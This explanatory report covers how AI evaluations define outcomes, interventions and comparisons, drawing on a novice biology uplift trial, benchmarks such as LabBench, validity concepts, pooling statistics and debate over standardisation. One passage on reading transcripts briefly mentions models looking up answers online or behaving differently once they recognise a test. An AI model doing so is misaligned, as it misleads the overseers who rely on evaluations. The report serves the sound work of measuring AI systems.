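# Standard definitions of outcomes and interventions in AI evaluation, and who can evaluate

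## What an evaluation has to define

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do, or what people can do with its help. Developers run evaluations before they release a model, and lawmakers now rely on them too. According to *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the EU AI Act mandates evaluations of the most advanced models, and New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 require public reporting of safety evaluations.

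The number or verdict an evaluation reports depends on how the evaluator defines four things. The outcome is the quantity reported, together with the rule for scoring it. The intervention is the thing under test, specified in full: the model version, its tools, prompts and safeguards, the time allowed, and any training its users receive. The comparison condition is what the intervention is measured against, such as internet search without AI. The construct is the capability or harm the evaluator wants to know about, for which the score is a proxy. Evaluators define these differently, so two figures for "biological uplift" may not be comparable.

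### A trial with laboratory novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) help people with almost no laboratory experience do the kind of work that building a virus requires. It is a human uplift study, which measures how access to AI changes people's performance on a task. In the summer of 2025, 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, over 39 four-hour sessions. They received objectives but no protocols, and had to find the methods themselves. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to an arm with AI and 76 to an arm with the internet alone.

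The intervention was access to frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, in addition to the ordinary internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests, so the trial measured what the models could contribute rather than what a member of the public could get from them. The organisers provided access but let participants decide how to use it. Participants used anywhere from almost no tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) to 1.4 million, and 40% of the AI arm never uploaded an image. Coaching people through every query would have been a different intervention. Repeating the trial now would also test a different one, because the vendors released new models even during the original trial.

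In the comparison condition, Hong and colleagues blocked chatbots, AI summaries in search engines, email and messaging, and let participants read forums but not post in them. This condition therefore represents a person working alone with a search engine. The same 77 people might have shown quite a different uplift if the comparison had been a person with a knowledgeable friend on the phone, or one with last year's models.

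The preregistered main outcome was the share of participants who completed all three tasks in a core sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Each task had a numerical pass mark, and the assessors did not know which arm a sample came from. Setting the pass marks still required judgement. After the trial ended but before unblinding, the team lowered the pass mark for virus production to a fifth of its original level because participants had received too little material for the original to be fair.

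Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). AI made no detectable difference to completion. Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues afterwards fitted a statistical model to the pooled successes and failures on all five tasks in the trial, which included pipetting and measuring RNA. From this model, they estimated that a novice with AI would succeed at a "typical" task of this kind about 1.4 times as often as one without.

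| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence completed (main outcome) | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Cell culture completed, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Cell culture completed, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 (1.02–1.63) |
| Core sequence, pooled model | modelled | modelled | 1.32 (0.69–2.35) |
| "Typical" task, pooled model | modelled | modelled | 1.42 (0.74–2.62) |

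Both "5.2% against 6.6%" and "1.4 times" report the trial correctly. The first is the main outcome, which the team chose before seeing the data. It is close to uninformative here because the team had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, and at the actual rates the trial had roughly a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds. The second comes from a pooled model that uses far more of the data, but the team built that model after seeing the results, and its interval runs from a loss of about a quarter to more than a doubling. Neither figure establishes an uplift or rules out a moderate one. The only interval in the table that excludes "no effect" comes from an analysis that leaves out 25 people after randomisation, which can upset the balance between the arms.

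A finer scoring rule changes the result again. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each, the AI arm was ahead at 21 of them. The definition of a single step can matter just as much. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went back to the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks. One step in the DNA task was to choose materials from a list. The original count passed anyone who requested the right materials, even if they also requested wrong ones, and 56 people in the AI arm passed. When Rodriguez and colleagues judged people by the materials they used in their final attempt, 33 passed, and 29 of those had also picked a workable method.

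Twelve people in the AI arm completed the task. Under the original rule, about one in five of those who had planned correctly succeeded at the bench, which suggests that lack of lab skill was the main obstacle. Under the new rule, the figure could be as high as 41%, which suggests that wrong advice from the models was also a large part of the problem. But people who chose the wrong materials might have failed at the bench anyway. The recount affects the explanation of why the help fell short, but it doesn't change the comparison on the main outcome.

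### The same elements in a benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which evaluators run on models without human participants. Its designers must settle the same questions as the designers of a trial. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) presents 20 tasks from the records of real drug-discovery and genomics work. An AI agent receives the records as they stood at some decision point and must commit to the next experiment. The construct is judgement about experiments, and the outcome is the average share of 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria that the agent meets. The criteria follow what the laboratory actually decided, so an agent with a different but equally sensible proposal could presumably lose marks, and its score may then understate its judgement.

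The intervention in a benchmark is a model plus its harness and settings. A harness is the software around a model during a test, which supplies the tasks, tools and memory and collects the answers. Reilly and colleagues ran each of five agents once per task, each in its own vendor's harness. GPT-6 Astra scored 40.8%, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 40.5% and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 18.4%, but these scores don't separate the model's contribution from the harness's. The intervention also includes time. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 5 minutes per task and Claude Opus 5.5 about 35, so a ten-minute limit would probably have separated their scores. It also includes elicitation, which is the work of prompting, equipping or tuning a model so that a test shows what it can do. One-sentence hints, for example, led the agents to apply knowledge they had failed to use unaided.

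The percentage can mean two things, which NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes in AI 800-3. "Benchmark accuracy" is how well a model does on the questions in the benchmark, while "generalized accuracy" is how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions. Twenty tasks, each run once, support a claim about LabBench much better than a claim about laboratory decisions in general.

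### Three kinds of validity

Evaluators have borrowed terms from the social sciences to describe how a result can mislead. Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the construct it is said to measure. Internal validity is the degree to which the intervention alone explains the difference in outcomes between the intervention and comparison conditions. External validity is the degree to which an effect holds for people, settings and systems outside the study.

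*Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, by Keller, Steed and Bergman, gives an example of a construct that is broader than what was measured. People claim that a model is good at mathematical reasoning when the benchmark measured its accuracy at answering maths problems. The gap between construct and measurement is wider in the novice trial. Participants did separate tasks with harmless materials and never joined them into one workflow, and the organisers supplied the laboratory and the stock. Passing all three core tasks shows that a person has some of the skills for building a virus, but not that they could build one.

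The trial has good internal validity. Randomisation balanced the arms, and although four people in the internet arm admitted to occasional use of AI tools, excluding them did not change the conclusions. External validity is the bigger concern. The participants came from greater Boston, and the models date from mid-2025. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, so the trial is a poor guide to what novices could do with current systems.

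### Five things that can be standardised

A call to "standardise evaluations" can mean standardising the vocabulary, the tasks and scoring, the test procedure, the reporting, or the threshold at which a result triggers action. People can agree on one of these without agreeing on the others.

A shared vocabulary is the most modest requirement, and evaluators do not yet have one. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) compares how leading organisations use the word "uplift". The research institute RAND uses it for any increase in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) uses it for the help that AI might give to bad actors. Anthropic uses it similarly but does not define a method. OpenAI, when it uses the word at all, has meant the improvement of one model version over another, with no human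 participants involved.

A measurement standard is a shared rule on what to measure and how to score it. If a second laboratory ran the novice trial's core sequence with the same pass marks, the two trials would share tasks and scoring, though they might still test different models on different people. Several of the 16 practitioners Paskov and colleagues interviewed want to make this kind of standardization routine through task libraries (shared collections of test tasks with instructions and scoring rules) and agreed comparison conditions.

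Test procedure concerns how to run an evaluation, whatever its content. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft procedure for benchmarks. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes another draft, which sets out a four-stage method for organisations to build their own evaluations instead of using one-size-fits-all tests. Organisations follow the same method but choose their own measures. A draft on uplift studies followed in November 2026 with NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

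A reporting standard is a rule on what an evaluator must disclose. Medicine has had one for decades called CONSORT, a checklist for publishing randomised trials. Hong and colleagues state that their study meets its 2025 version, but they could have met it equally well with cell culture as their main outcome, because CONSORT does not specify which outcome to use. For AI, the STREAM framework covers reports of chemical and biological model evaluations, but it excludes randomised trials with human participants.

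Thresholds turn a result into a decision. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards once a model doubles novices' success on a typical task. The novice trial's interval of 0.74 to 2.62 includes both no effect (1) and a doubling (2), so it could not show whether the safeguards were required. If the threshold had been a tripling, the same result would have indicated fairly clearly that they were not. Hong and colleagues note that the field has no consensus on how much novice uplift is meaningful, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* adds that many existing thresholds do not specify whether the human baseline already has AI help.

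### Who evaluates today

Developers test their own models. For example, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a 100-task benchmark and uses it to compare GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor. A third-party evaluator is a person or organization that evaluates systems it did not develop. Third-party evaluators include government institutes in Britain and the United States, where NIST's centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. They also include non-profits such as RAND, SecureBio and METR, university researchers, and firms such as Gamow Labs, which made LabBench.

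The interviews by Paskov and colleagues give a rough idea of who conducts uplift studies. Seven of the 16 practitioners worked at independent research institutions, six at universities, one in government, one at an AI company and one elsewhere. The sample surely underrepresents developers, because Paskov and colleagues approached people in industry several times and got little response, which they attributed to limits on what those people may disclose. Third parties also don't always work independently of developers. Active Site, a research organisation, ran the novice trial, but its funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, and staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind helped with the design. The funders had no authority over it.

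Opinions differ on how much evaluators should standardize. One position is that shared definitions of outcomes and interventions would let more researchers evaluate, because newcomers would not have to invent their own. A second is that shared definitions would limit measurement to what evaluators can already agree on and score, and so neglect harms that nobody has yet clearly defined. A third is that every evaluator should disclose the same facts about a test but remain free to choose what to measure.

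## The case that shared definitions let more people evaluate

People who favour shared definitions argue that these would let newcomers skip much of the work of designing an evaluation. Before collecting data, a team that wants to test whether AI helps novices in a laboratory has to choose tasks, check that they represent something that matters, set pass marks, pilot the test and decide what the comparison group may use. Most teams do this alone, and their results are hard to combine. Shared definitions would also make a small study more useful, because other people could combine it with their own.

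### What practitioners would share

The fullest evidence on the design work comes from interviews by Paskov and colleagues. In July and August 2025 they approached 53 people who had run or were running human uplift studies, and 16 agreed to talk. Of the 16 studies they discussed, nine were published, four were under review and three were unlikely to be published, for commercial or security reasons. Six were in biology, and the rest were in software engineering, cybersecurity, medicine and other fields. All but one were randomised trials with an AI arm and a control arm. The median study had 110 participants. The smallest had fewer than 20 and the largest nearly 5,000, but only three had more than 1,000. Ten of the 16 practitioners had worked on just one uplift study, so many teams are presumably learning the method as they go.

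Paskov and colleagues sorted what they heard into nine challenges and nine solutions. Most of the solutions apply to several challenges, but the table pairs each solution with one challenge it clearly addresses.

| Challenge | What goes wrong | Proposed solution |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Tasks are unrealistic or cover few of the routes to harm | Shared task libraries |
| Control conditions | Studies compare AI with different things | Conventions for baselines and controls |
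| Recruitment | The people of interest are unavailable or expensive | Natural experiments during staged product launches |
| AI literacy | Participants differ in how well they use AI | Measuring skill, or training everyone first |
| Intervention fidelity | The model changes during the study | Access to fixed model versions |
| Interference | The control group gets AI help, directly or from others | Monitoring, separation and amnesties for people who admit it |
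| Expectancy | People know they have AI and act accordingly | Statistical analysis after the trial |
| Documentation | Secrecy keeps methods out of reports | Advisory boards and tiered access to details |
| Interpretation | Readers apply a result to other models or later years | All of the above |

The ninth solution, which the table leaves out, is to use AI to speed up research, for instance by replacing participants in a pilot with AI agents.

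The solution closest to a shared definition is the task library. Interviewees expected "huge economies of scale" from it, because a consortium could contribute tasks without any member paying for the whole set. The novice trial's team had to lower a pass mark after the trial had ended, and a second team using a tested version of that task would not have to do the same. Interviewees also expected libraries to broaden what evaluators measure. A single study can follow only a few of the routes by which someone might cause harm, and finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule out uplift on the others. Teams that share a library could deliberately cover different routes.

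A task library's value depends on the quality of its tasks, so one interviewee suggested asking domain experts and decision-makers, before a study starts, how well each task represents the real activity and what a given result would imply. Others wanted scores for sub-tasks, which still provide some information when few people finish the whole task.

The second proposal concerns what AI is compared with. In some studies the control group has only basic internet search; in others, it has human experts or alternative software. One interviewee pointed out that programmers already had autocomplete before AI coding assistants, so a study of these assistants measures their advantage over autocomplete. Paskov and colleagues distinguish the control, the comparison group within one study, from the baseline, the reference point for comparing results across studies or over time. Interviewees wanted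 researchers to state both, name the tool or workflow that AI displaces, and, where feasible, adopt standard bundles for common settings such as academic research or professional services.

These opinions come from people who had already managed to start a study. They show what makes the work laborious, but not how many others gave up or never tried. We would need that number to predict how many new evaluators a library would bring in. RAND first released the study as a working paper, *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), in a series that may not go through formal peer review.

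A library of roughly this kind already exists for benchmarks. Inspect, a testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs, offers more than 200 pre-built evaluations, according to *What Does an Evaluation License?* (2026), and outside contributors supply many of them. A newcomer can run one without writing a question or a scoring rule. Much of the work falls to the maintainers instead. The automated checks described in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) cover only the basics, so the maintainers also test by hand and repeat those tests when an evaluation changes. This still takes less work in total than if every user did it separately.

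However, somebody has to pay the maintainers. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), which presents a common format and repository for evaluation results, describes evaluation infrastructure as a public good because everyone needs it, but no single organisation gains enough to build it alone. Paskov and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about uplift studies and look to public and philanthropic funders.

### From an objective to a working test

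The closest thing to a starter manual is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) describes the guide's readers as third-party evaluators and organisations that assess models for governments and businesses.

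Suppose a small firm wants to compare how well several models answer graduate-level science questions. Following the guide, it first writes down why it is testing and how it defines that ability, including what the definition leaves out. Then it surveys existing benchmarks, many of which come installed in Inspect or in Moonshot, a similar framework. For each candidate, it reads some questions, checks how the benchmark grades answers, and asks whether the questions are too easy to separate the best models or may have leaked into the models' training data.

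The next step is the protocol, which fixes the questions, prompts, model settings and scoring. The firm will probably need to adjust the prompts to get the best performance from the models. The Network warns that tuning on the same questions that produce the final score is one of the most common serious mistakes, and it recommends splitting the questions into three separate sets. With a benchmark of 200 questions, the firm might explore with 4, tune on 146 and keep 50 unseen for the final result.

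The firm then writes the code, labels the code's version, and tries a small run before paying for a full one. It keeps complete logs and records the model version and settings. Throughout, the firm debugs by reading transcripts, especially of failures and odd results, to find out whether a model misread the instructions, refused to answer, looked up the answers online or behaved differently because it recognised a test. It also compares its early scores with published ones, since a large gap may mean the provider is serving a degraded version of the model.

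These steps give the firm a sound procedure, but the result may still be imprecise. With 50 final questions and a score of 70%, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way, which is too wide to tell two good models apart. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and tells evaluators to balance the number of questions against cost.

The guide also says that evaluators comparing models should always keep the outcome fixed by using the same scoring criteria and graders. Prompts and settings, which are part of the intervention, can vary with the purpose of the test, because a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly and hide what the second can do.

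The Network's guide starts with existing automated tests because the Network expects newcomers to start there. Automated scoring is consistent and can handle many answers, although the Network warns that it can also distort the choice of what to measure. Existing tests seem a reasonable place to begin, but the guide leaves out how to build a new evaluation and several harder kinds of test, including human uplift studies. It also leaves out how to interpret results, so a newcomer who finishes it has learned to run tests that use other people's definitions but still needs help understanding the scores.

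Whether the guide will bring in more evaluators is unknown. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) predicts only that agreement among the institutes "should enhance comparability". Evaluators can also take part without deciding what to measure. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reports that Kenya contributed new fraud and phishing tasks to the Network's joint test of AI agents but did not lead a strand of the exercise or set the scoring.

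### Rules for trials

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* contains the most detailed proposal for uplift studies. Its 33 guidelines rest on five principles: construct validity, internal validity, external validity, statistical conclusion validity (whether the statistical evidence is strong enough for the claim), and the ability of outsiders to see, repeat and verify the work.

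Three of the guidelines directly concern definitions. Under Guideline 26, researchers should choose a single main outcome before the experiment, or a composite with justified weights, and state how large an effect would matter in practice. Under Guideline 25, they should justify the control condition and keep everything except AI access the same across the arms. Under Guideline 5, they should report the figures needed to combine studies later, such as group sizes, means and standard deviations, along with factors that might change the effect.

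A template for claims also makes a study's definitions hard to overlook. Filled in with Hong and colleagues' figures for the novice trial, it would read roughly as follows. Among people with almost no laboratory experience, assignment to mid-2025 models plus the internet, rather than the internet alone, changed completion of the core sequence over 39 sessions by an estimated −1.4 percentage points (95% interval −9.9 to 6.9). Any claim about other people or newer models needs more evidence.

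*Principles and Guidelines* slightly overstates the problem when it argues that policymakers cannot aggregate findings across studies with different definitions, outcome measures and methods of analysis. Analysts often convert different outcomes to a common scale by dividing each effect by the spread of scores in its study. *A Meta-Analysis of LLM Effects on Students across Qualification, Socialisation, and Subjectification* (2025) combined 123 results on knowledge, skills and academic performance this way and found an average gain of about 0.75 standard deviations. But an average gain in standard deviations across a mixture of tests is of little use to someone who has promised to act when a model doubles novices' success at a particular task.

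Studies in biology can measure very different outcomes. Hong and colleagues counted people who completed laboratory tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) scored novices' responses to benchmark questions. One of its secondary measures was the share of responses showing confidence, which was 33 percentage points higher with AI. Averaging that result with the number of people who grew cells would produce a figure with no clear meaning.

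The guidelines mostly govern how researchers choose and report an outcome, so they don't solve this by themselves. Two teams could follow all 33, choose different main outcomes and still be unable to pool their results. They would also need something like the task library, which supplies the outcome itself.

The guidelines could even keep some newcomers out. *Principles and Guidelines* acknowledges that the requirements may be hard for some teams, but expresses doubt about a lighter version because the guidelines depend on one another. It proposes templates, power calculators and training to make compliance easier. Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves studies.

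### What pooling adds

An invented example illustrates the statistical part of the case. Suppose 20% of people complete a task without AI and 35% complete it with AI, a true effect of 15 percentage points, which many people would consider important. Suppose also that a study has 55 people in each arm, for a total of 110, the median in the interview study.

Even so, one such study will probably miss it. The variance of the measured difference, which describes how much it would bounce around by chance if the team repeated the study, is

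(0.20 × 0.80 + 0.35 × 0.65) / 55 = 0.00705

and its square root, the standard error, is 8.4 percentage points. At the usual 5% significance level the measured difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors, or 16.5 points. Since the true difference is only 15, the study will detect it about 43% of the time. This chance of detecting a real effect is called power. The lucky studies that do detect it will also exaggerate it, because any result below 16.5 points fails the test.

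Now suppose three teams each run a study of this size. If they choose different outcomes, each with the same 43% power, then about three times in four some of the studies will find a significant effect and others won't. A policymaker would see conflicting evidence even though AI helped in every study. If the teams share an outcome, an analyst can average the three differences. For studies of equal size, the variance of that average is

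variance = (within-study variance + between-study variance) / number of studies

The within-study variance is the 0.00705 above. The between-study variance is how much the true effect varies from one study to the next. If it is zero, three studies together have a standard error of 4.8 points and about 87% power. If the true effect has a standard deviation of 10 points across studies, the between-study variance is 0.10 squared, or 0.01, which is larger than the within-study variance.

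| Design | Standard error (points) | Difference needed for significance (points) | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| One study | 8.4 | 16.5 | 43% |
| Three studies, same true effect | 4.8 | 9.5 | 87% |
| Three studies, true effects vary | 7.5 | 14.8 | 51% |
| Six studies, true effects vary | 5.3 | 10.4 | 80% |

Pooling matters more under the stricter threshold in *Principles and Guidelines*, which asks for a p-value below 0.005 for new claims about the effects of AI. At that threshold, one study with 55 people per arm would have about 15% power, while three such studies with the same true effect would have about 61% when pooled. A single team would need around 230 people per arm to reach 80%. According to the paper, a less strict threshold may suit direct replications. Shared definitions make direct replication possible, so a small team repeating an established task could have a less strict threshold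 to meet than one inventing its own.

### Differences that a common outcome leaves in place

The drop in statistical power from 87% to 51% is the main statistical objection to the case. Three teams may use the same task and pass mark but recruit different participants, such as undergraduates or technicians, test different models, and give users different amounts of training. A common outcome doesn't remove these differences. Recruiting more people for the same three studies helps only up to a point, because it reduces the variance within each study but not the variance between studies. Even with unlimited participants, the three studies in the example would have only about 74% power.

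The example also overstates the benefit of pooling, because it treats the between-study variance as known. In practice analysts have to estimate it, and three studies provide very little data for doing so. Jackson and Turner (2017), in *Power analysis for random-effects meta-analysis*, examined 1,991 meta-analyses from Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. They found that analysts usually needed five or more studies to be reasonably sure that pooling would have more power than the individual studies.

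Variation among real AI studies may well exceed the variation in the example. In the meta-analysis of students, genuine differences accounted for 81% to 88% of the variation in measured effects, compared with 59% in the example, and chance accounted for the rest. At 88%, the three pooled studies would have about 19% power, less than half that of the single study when its true effect is known to be 15 points. The comparison is rough because the student studies also differed in their outcomes, and a shared outcome would have removed an unknown part of the variation.

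Supporters of shared definitions can still reasonably answer that when studies differ in task, model and participants all at once, no one can tell which difference made their results disagree. If the task and comparison condition are the same, a disagreement has to come from the models, the participants, the way the teams ran the studies, or chance. Three studies aren't enough to tell which, but teams that share a task can plan how their studies differ, for example by giving the same model to undergraduates in one study and technicians in another. They can also measure each participant's experience with AI before the trial, as the guidelines recommend, and check whether it explains the disagreement.

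An average from trials of last year's models may also be a poor guide to the effect of a new model, which is what someone deciding whether to release it needs to know. Pooling is most useful when several teams test the same model, or similar ones, within a short period. The teams have to coordinate timing and access, use a common definition, and release their results. For three of the 16 studies in the interviews, the researchers did not expect to release theirs.

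## The case that shared definitions narrow what is measured

Pooling helps only with outcomes that several teams have agreed to measure. Critics worry that once a few outcomes become standard, evaluators will stop looking for other harms, especially those that are harder to define or more expensive to test. Their case rests on four mechanisms that would make this likely, though whether it has already happened is an empirical question.

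### What a machine can score

A standard is useful only if many teams can apply it, and applying it costs least when software does the scoring. Suppose a committee wants a shared measure of whether chatbots give harmful medical advice. It cares about what patients do after reading the advice, but following patients takes months, so it writes 500 questions with known answers and counts how many a model gets right. Teams adopt the test because it is cheap to run, and their published results give other teams a reason to use it too. Patients' behaviour then goes unmeasured, even though no one decided that it doesn't matter.

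The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises newcomers in its guide to start with automated tests, but it acknowledges that automated scoring can create "selection pressure" towards constructs that machines score easily. Evaluators may then measure a proxy instead of what they wanted to know. The Network advises them to justify the choice to automate and to check a sample of machine scores against human judgements. That check will find inaccurate machine scores, but it won't find harms that nobody tried to measure because no machine could grade them.

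For example, of the core abilities AI agents use to work together, only reasoning about what others think has a fairly mature set of benchmarks, according to *Single-Agent Scaling Fails Multi-Agent Intelligence* (2025). Few researchers have adopted the games and simulations that test planning among several agents, partly because these interactive tests need many steps and repeated runs, while a question-and-answer dataset needs a single pass and produces a simple accuracy figure. The easier tests are a poor substitute, because models with similar scores on single-agent tasks often differ markedly in how well they plan with others.

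Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Reality Check*, apply the argument to benchmarks in general. Benchmarks measure a system's immediate output, such as its accuracy or toxicity. They can't show how people act on that output or how those people's work changes over time. Schwartz and colleagues attribute the reliance on fixed datasets and tightly constrained tasks to the need for scale.

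However, this pressure comes from cost and would exist without a standard. A poor team free to choose any test would probably still choose one that a machine can score. A standard makes it more likely that poor teams all choose the same one.

### Rewarded and unrewarded work

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model what happens when an employer can measure only part of a job. They illustrate the model with proposals to pay teachers by their students' test scores. The tests measure basic skills but not curiosity, creative thinking or the ability to speak and write well. A teacher's time is limited, so spending more of it on tested skills tends to leave less for the others. Pay therefore affects what teachers work on as well as how hard they work.

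If the tests measure basic skills without error, the best reward for tested work in this model is

reward = value of tested work − (value of untested work × untested work lost per extra unit of tested work)

Suppose a unit of tested work is worth 10 to the school, a unit of untested work is worth 8, and each extra unit of tested work displaces half a unit of untested work. The best reward for a unit of tested work is then 10 − (8 × 0.5) = 6. If each extra unit displaces a whole unit of untested work, the best reward is only 2. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that when unmeasured work is indispensable, such as a builder's attention to detail when remodelling a house, the best contract pays a fixed wage and no bonus for measured performance.

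The rewards in AI evaluation are less direct than wages. Developers may win customers with good scores on standard tests, and evaluators may win funding by running recognised tests. If the standard definitions cover three harms, both have a reason to shift effort towards those three.

The conclusion depends on tested and untested work competing. If running standard tests trains staff or pays for a laboratory, it may make other tests cheaper. Rewarding tested work then increases untested work too, and the best reward rises above the value of the tested work itself. People who favour task libraries in effect expect the two kinds of work to complement each other, while their critics expect them to compete.

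Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, adapted the model to benchmarks. A benchmark designer decides how much each question counts, and a developer responds by working on whatever raises the total most cheaply. Most designers simply average the questions, which treats them all as equally valuable. For a benchmark with one question, Haupt and colleagues derive the best weight as

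weight = value × improvability / (improvability + risk aversion × noise)

Improvability is how readily a developer's spending raises the score, and noise is how much the score varies by chance. A socially valuable question should count for less if its results are noisy, because risk-averse developers will hesitate to invest in it.

Haupt and colleagues then audited OLMES, a standard set of questions drawn from well-known benchmarks. Very few of the questions related to activities that workers wanted AI to improve. Haupt and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of social value, which came from a survey of 1,500 workers, leaves out safety, among other things. The audit shows what the questions cover, but not whether developers neglected other work because of them. Haupt and colleagues would keep shared benchmarks, but want designers to choose the questions and weights more carefully.

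### One route read as all routes

People often read a result on a standard task as if it covered a whole category of harm. Suppose there are four routes to some biological harm, and a committee standardises a test of the one that novices can attempt safely. A team finds that AI gives no help on that route. Its report is accurate, but someone summarises it as "no biological uplift", and an official relies on the summary.

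An attacker needs only one route that works. Suppose there are four possible routes, and AI has an independent 20% chance of helping substantially with each. The chance that it helps with at least one is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. If a perfectly accurate test shows that AI doesn't help substantially with the first route, the chance falls to 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. It stays at 49% if four more teams repeat the same test and get the same result, although five matching reports will look much more reassuring than one. The test would be more informative if the routes were related, for example because the same laboratory skill limited all four.

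The risk is greater when a test becomes standard before anyone has examined what it measures. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of 445 language model benchmarks, more than half of which used a contested definition of their concept or none at all. For nearly half, the developers had published no argument or evidence that the benchmark measured what they said it did. Supporters of shared definitions could cite the same figures to show what happens when everyone works alone, but reusing a weak definition doesn't repair it. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes how, between 2018 and 2023, researchers built new benchmarks from older datasets, often without checking whether the underlying constructs were still valid. Papers announcing new models came to report some of these benchmarks routinely.

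### One scale for different harms

Suppose model A scores 90 out of 100 for refusing to help with weapons and 60 for treating demographic groups equally, while model B scores 70 and 85. With equal weights, B ranks higher, by 77.5 to 75. If refusing to help with weapons counts for 70% of the total, A ranks higher, by 81 to 74.5. The measurements are the same in both cases, so the ranking depends on a judgement about which harm matters more. Readers who see only the total cannot see that judgement or disagree with it.

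*Measuring the Machine* criticises leaderboards because they compressed varied behaviour into one number and so "subtly standardized what counted as progress". People disagree about which harms a shared definition should cover. In March, NIST (2026) presented a set of tasks that included removing references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from its AI risk framework.

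A standard can, however, require separate results for each harm, and a single total can be published with its weights. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a review of the field, notes that single scores can obscure distinct aspects of quality, but it lists proposals for shared tools that combine several complementary measures. *BenCSSmark* (2026) proposes benchmarks for the social sciences while warning that too much standardisation could silence "context, uncertainty, and disagreement". To guard against this, it suggests labelling the data in several ways, for instance by period and discipline, and continuing to add datasets that raise new questions.

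### Five teams and ten harms

A shared standard can make results comparable but reduce the number of harms measured. Suppose AI might contribute to ten harms, and five teams can each run three tests. Choosing freely, they cover eight harms, seven of them twice and one once. Every team uses its own definitions, so nobody can compare the results. Then a standards body selects three of the ten harms, and funders expect every team to test for them. The teams now cover only three harms, but they have five comparable results on each.

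Suppose also that AI helps with only one of the ten harms, the dangerous one, and that a single trial of it has a 43% chance of detecting the effect, as in the pooling example. Two separate trials have a 68% chance that at least one of them detects it, and five pooled trials have a 98% chance if the true effect is the same in all five. If the dangerous harm is equally likely to be any of the ten, the overall chances of finding it are

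free choice: (0.7 × 0.68) + (0.1 × 0.43) = 52%

three standard harms: 0.3 × 0.98 = 29%

Under the standard, the teams are very likely to detect the effect if they test for the dangerous harm, but seven times out of ten they don't test for it. A standards body that knows which harms are most likely can reverse the result. If the three it selects are ones the teams would otherwise have tested twice, the standard does better when there is at least a 60% chance that the dangerous harm is among them. The comparison also makes free choice look slightly better than it is, because 15 separate trials produce more false alarms than three pooled analyses.

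### Objections to NIST's drafts

Civil rights groups believe NIST has left out some of the harms that matter most. On 31 March 2026, 18 organisations responded to the agency's draft guidance with the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). The Alliance had applied the draft to several language models that recommended houses to potential buyers, to test for racial bias and steering (directing people towards or away from neighbourhoods because of their race). It concluded that the most consequential decisions come at the start, when evaluators define what to measure and why.

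To fill the gaps they identified, the signatories wanted evaluators in high-stakes fields to test for disparate treatment, where a model responds differently to otherwise identical requests from different groups, and disparate impact, where its outputs leave some groups worse off. They asked for benchmarks specific to housing, lending, criminal justice, employment and other fields, with results broken down by race, sex, disability and other protected characteristics. They also asked NIST to recommend human review, field testing and monitoring after release alongside automated benchmarks. In the housing test, people who checked the raw data found invented content and faulty prompts that the automated scoring had missed.

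The letter supports the critics' view of the problem but not a move away from standards. The signatories praised NIST's attempt to make evaluation consistent, and most of their requests would add requirements to the guidance. Princeton University, commenting on the same draft, similarly argued that accuracy was not enough and that reliability should be an evaluation objective in its own right. The draft was also less restrictive than a fixed list of harms would be, since NIST intended adoption to be voluntary and evaluators would still set their own objectives. The signatories worried that evaluators could follow the draft carefully and still overlook discrimination.

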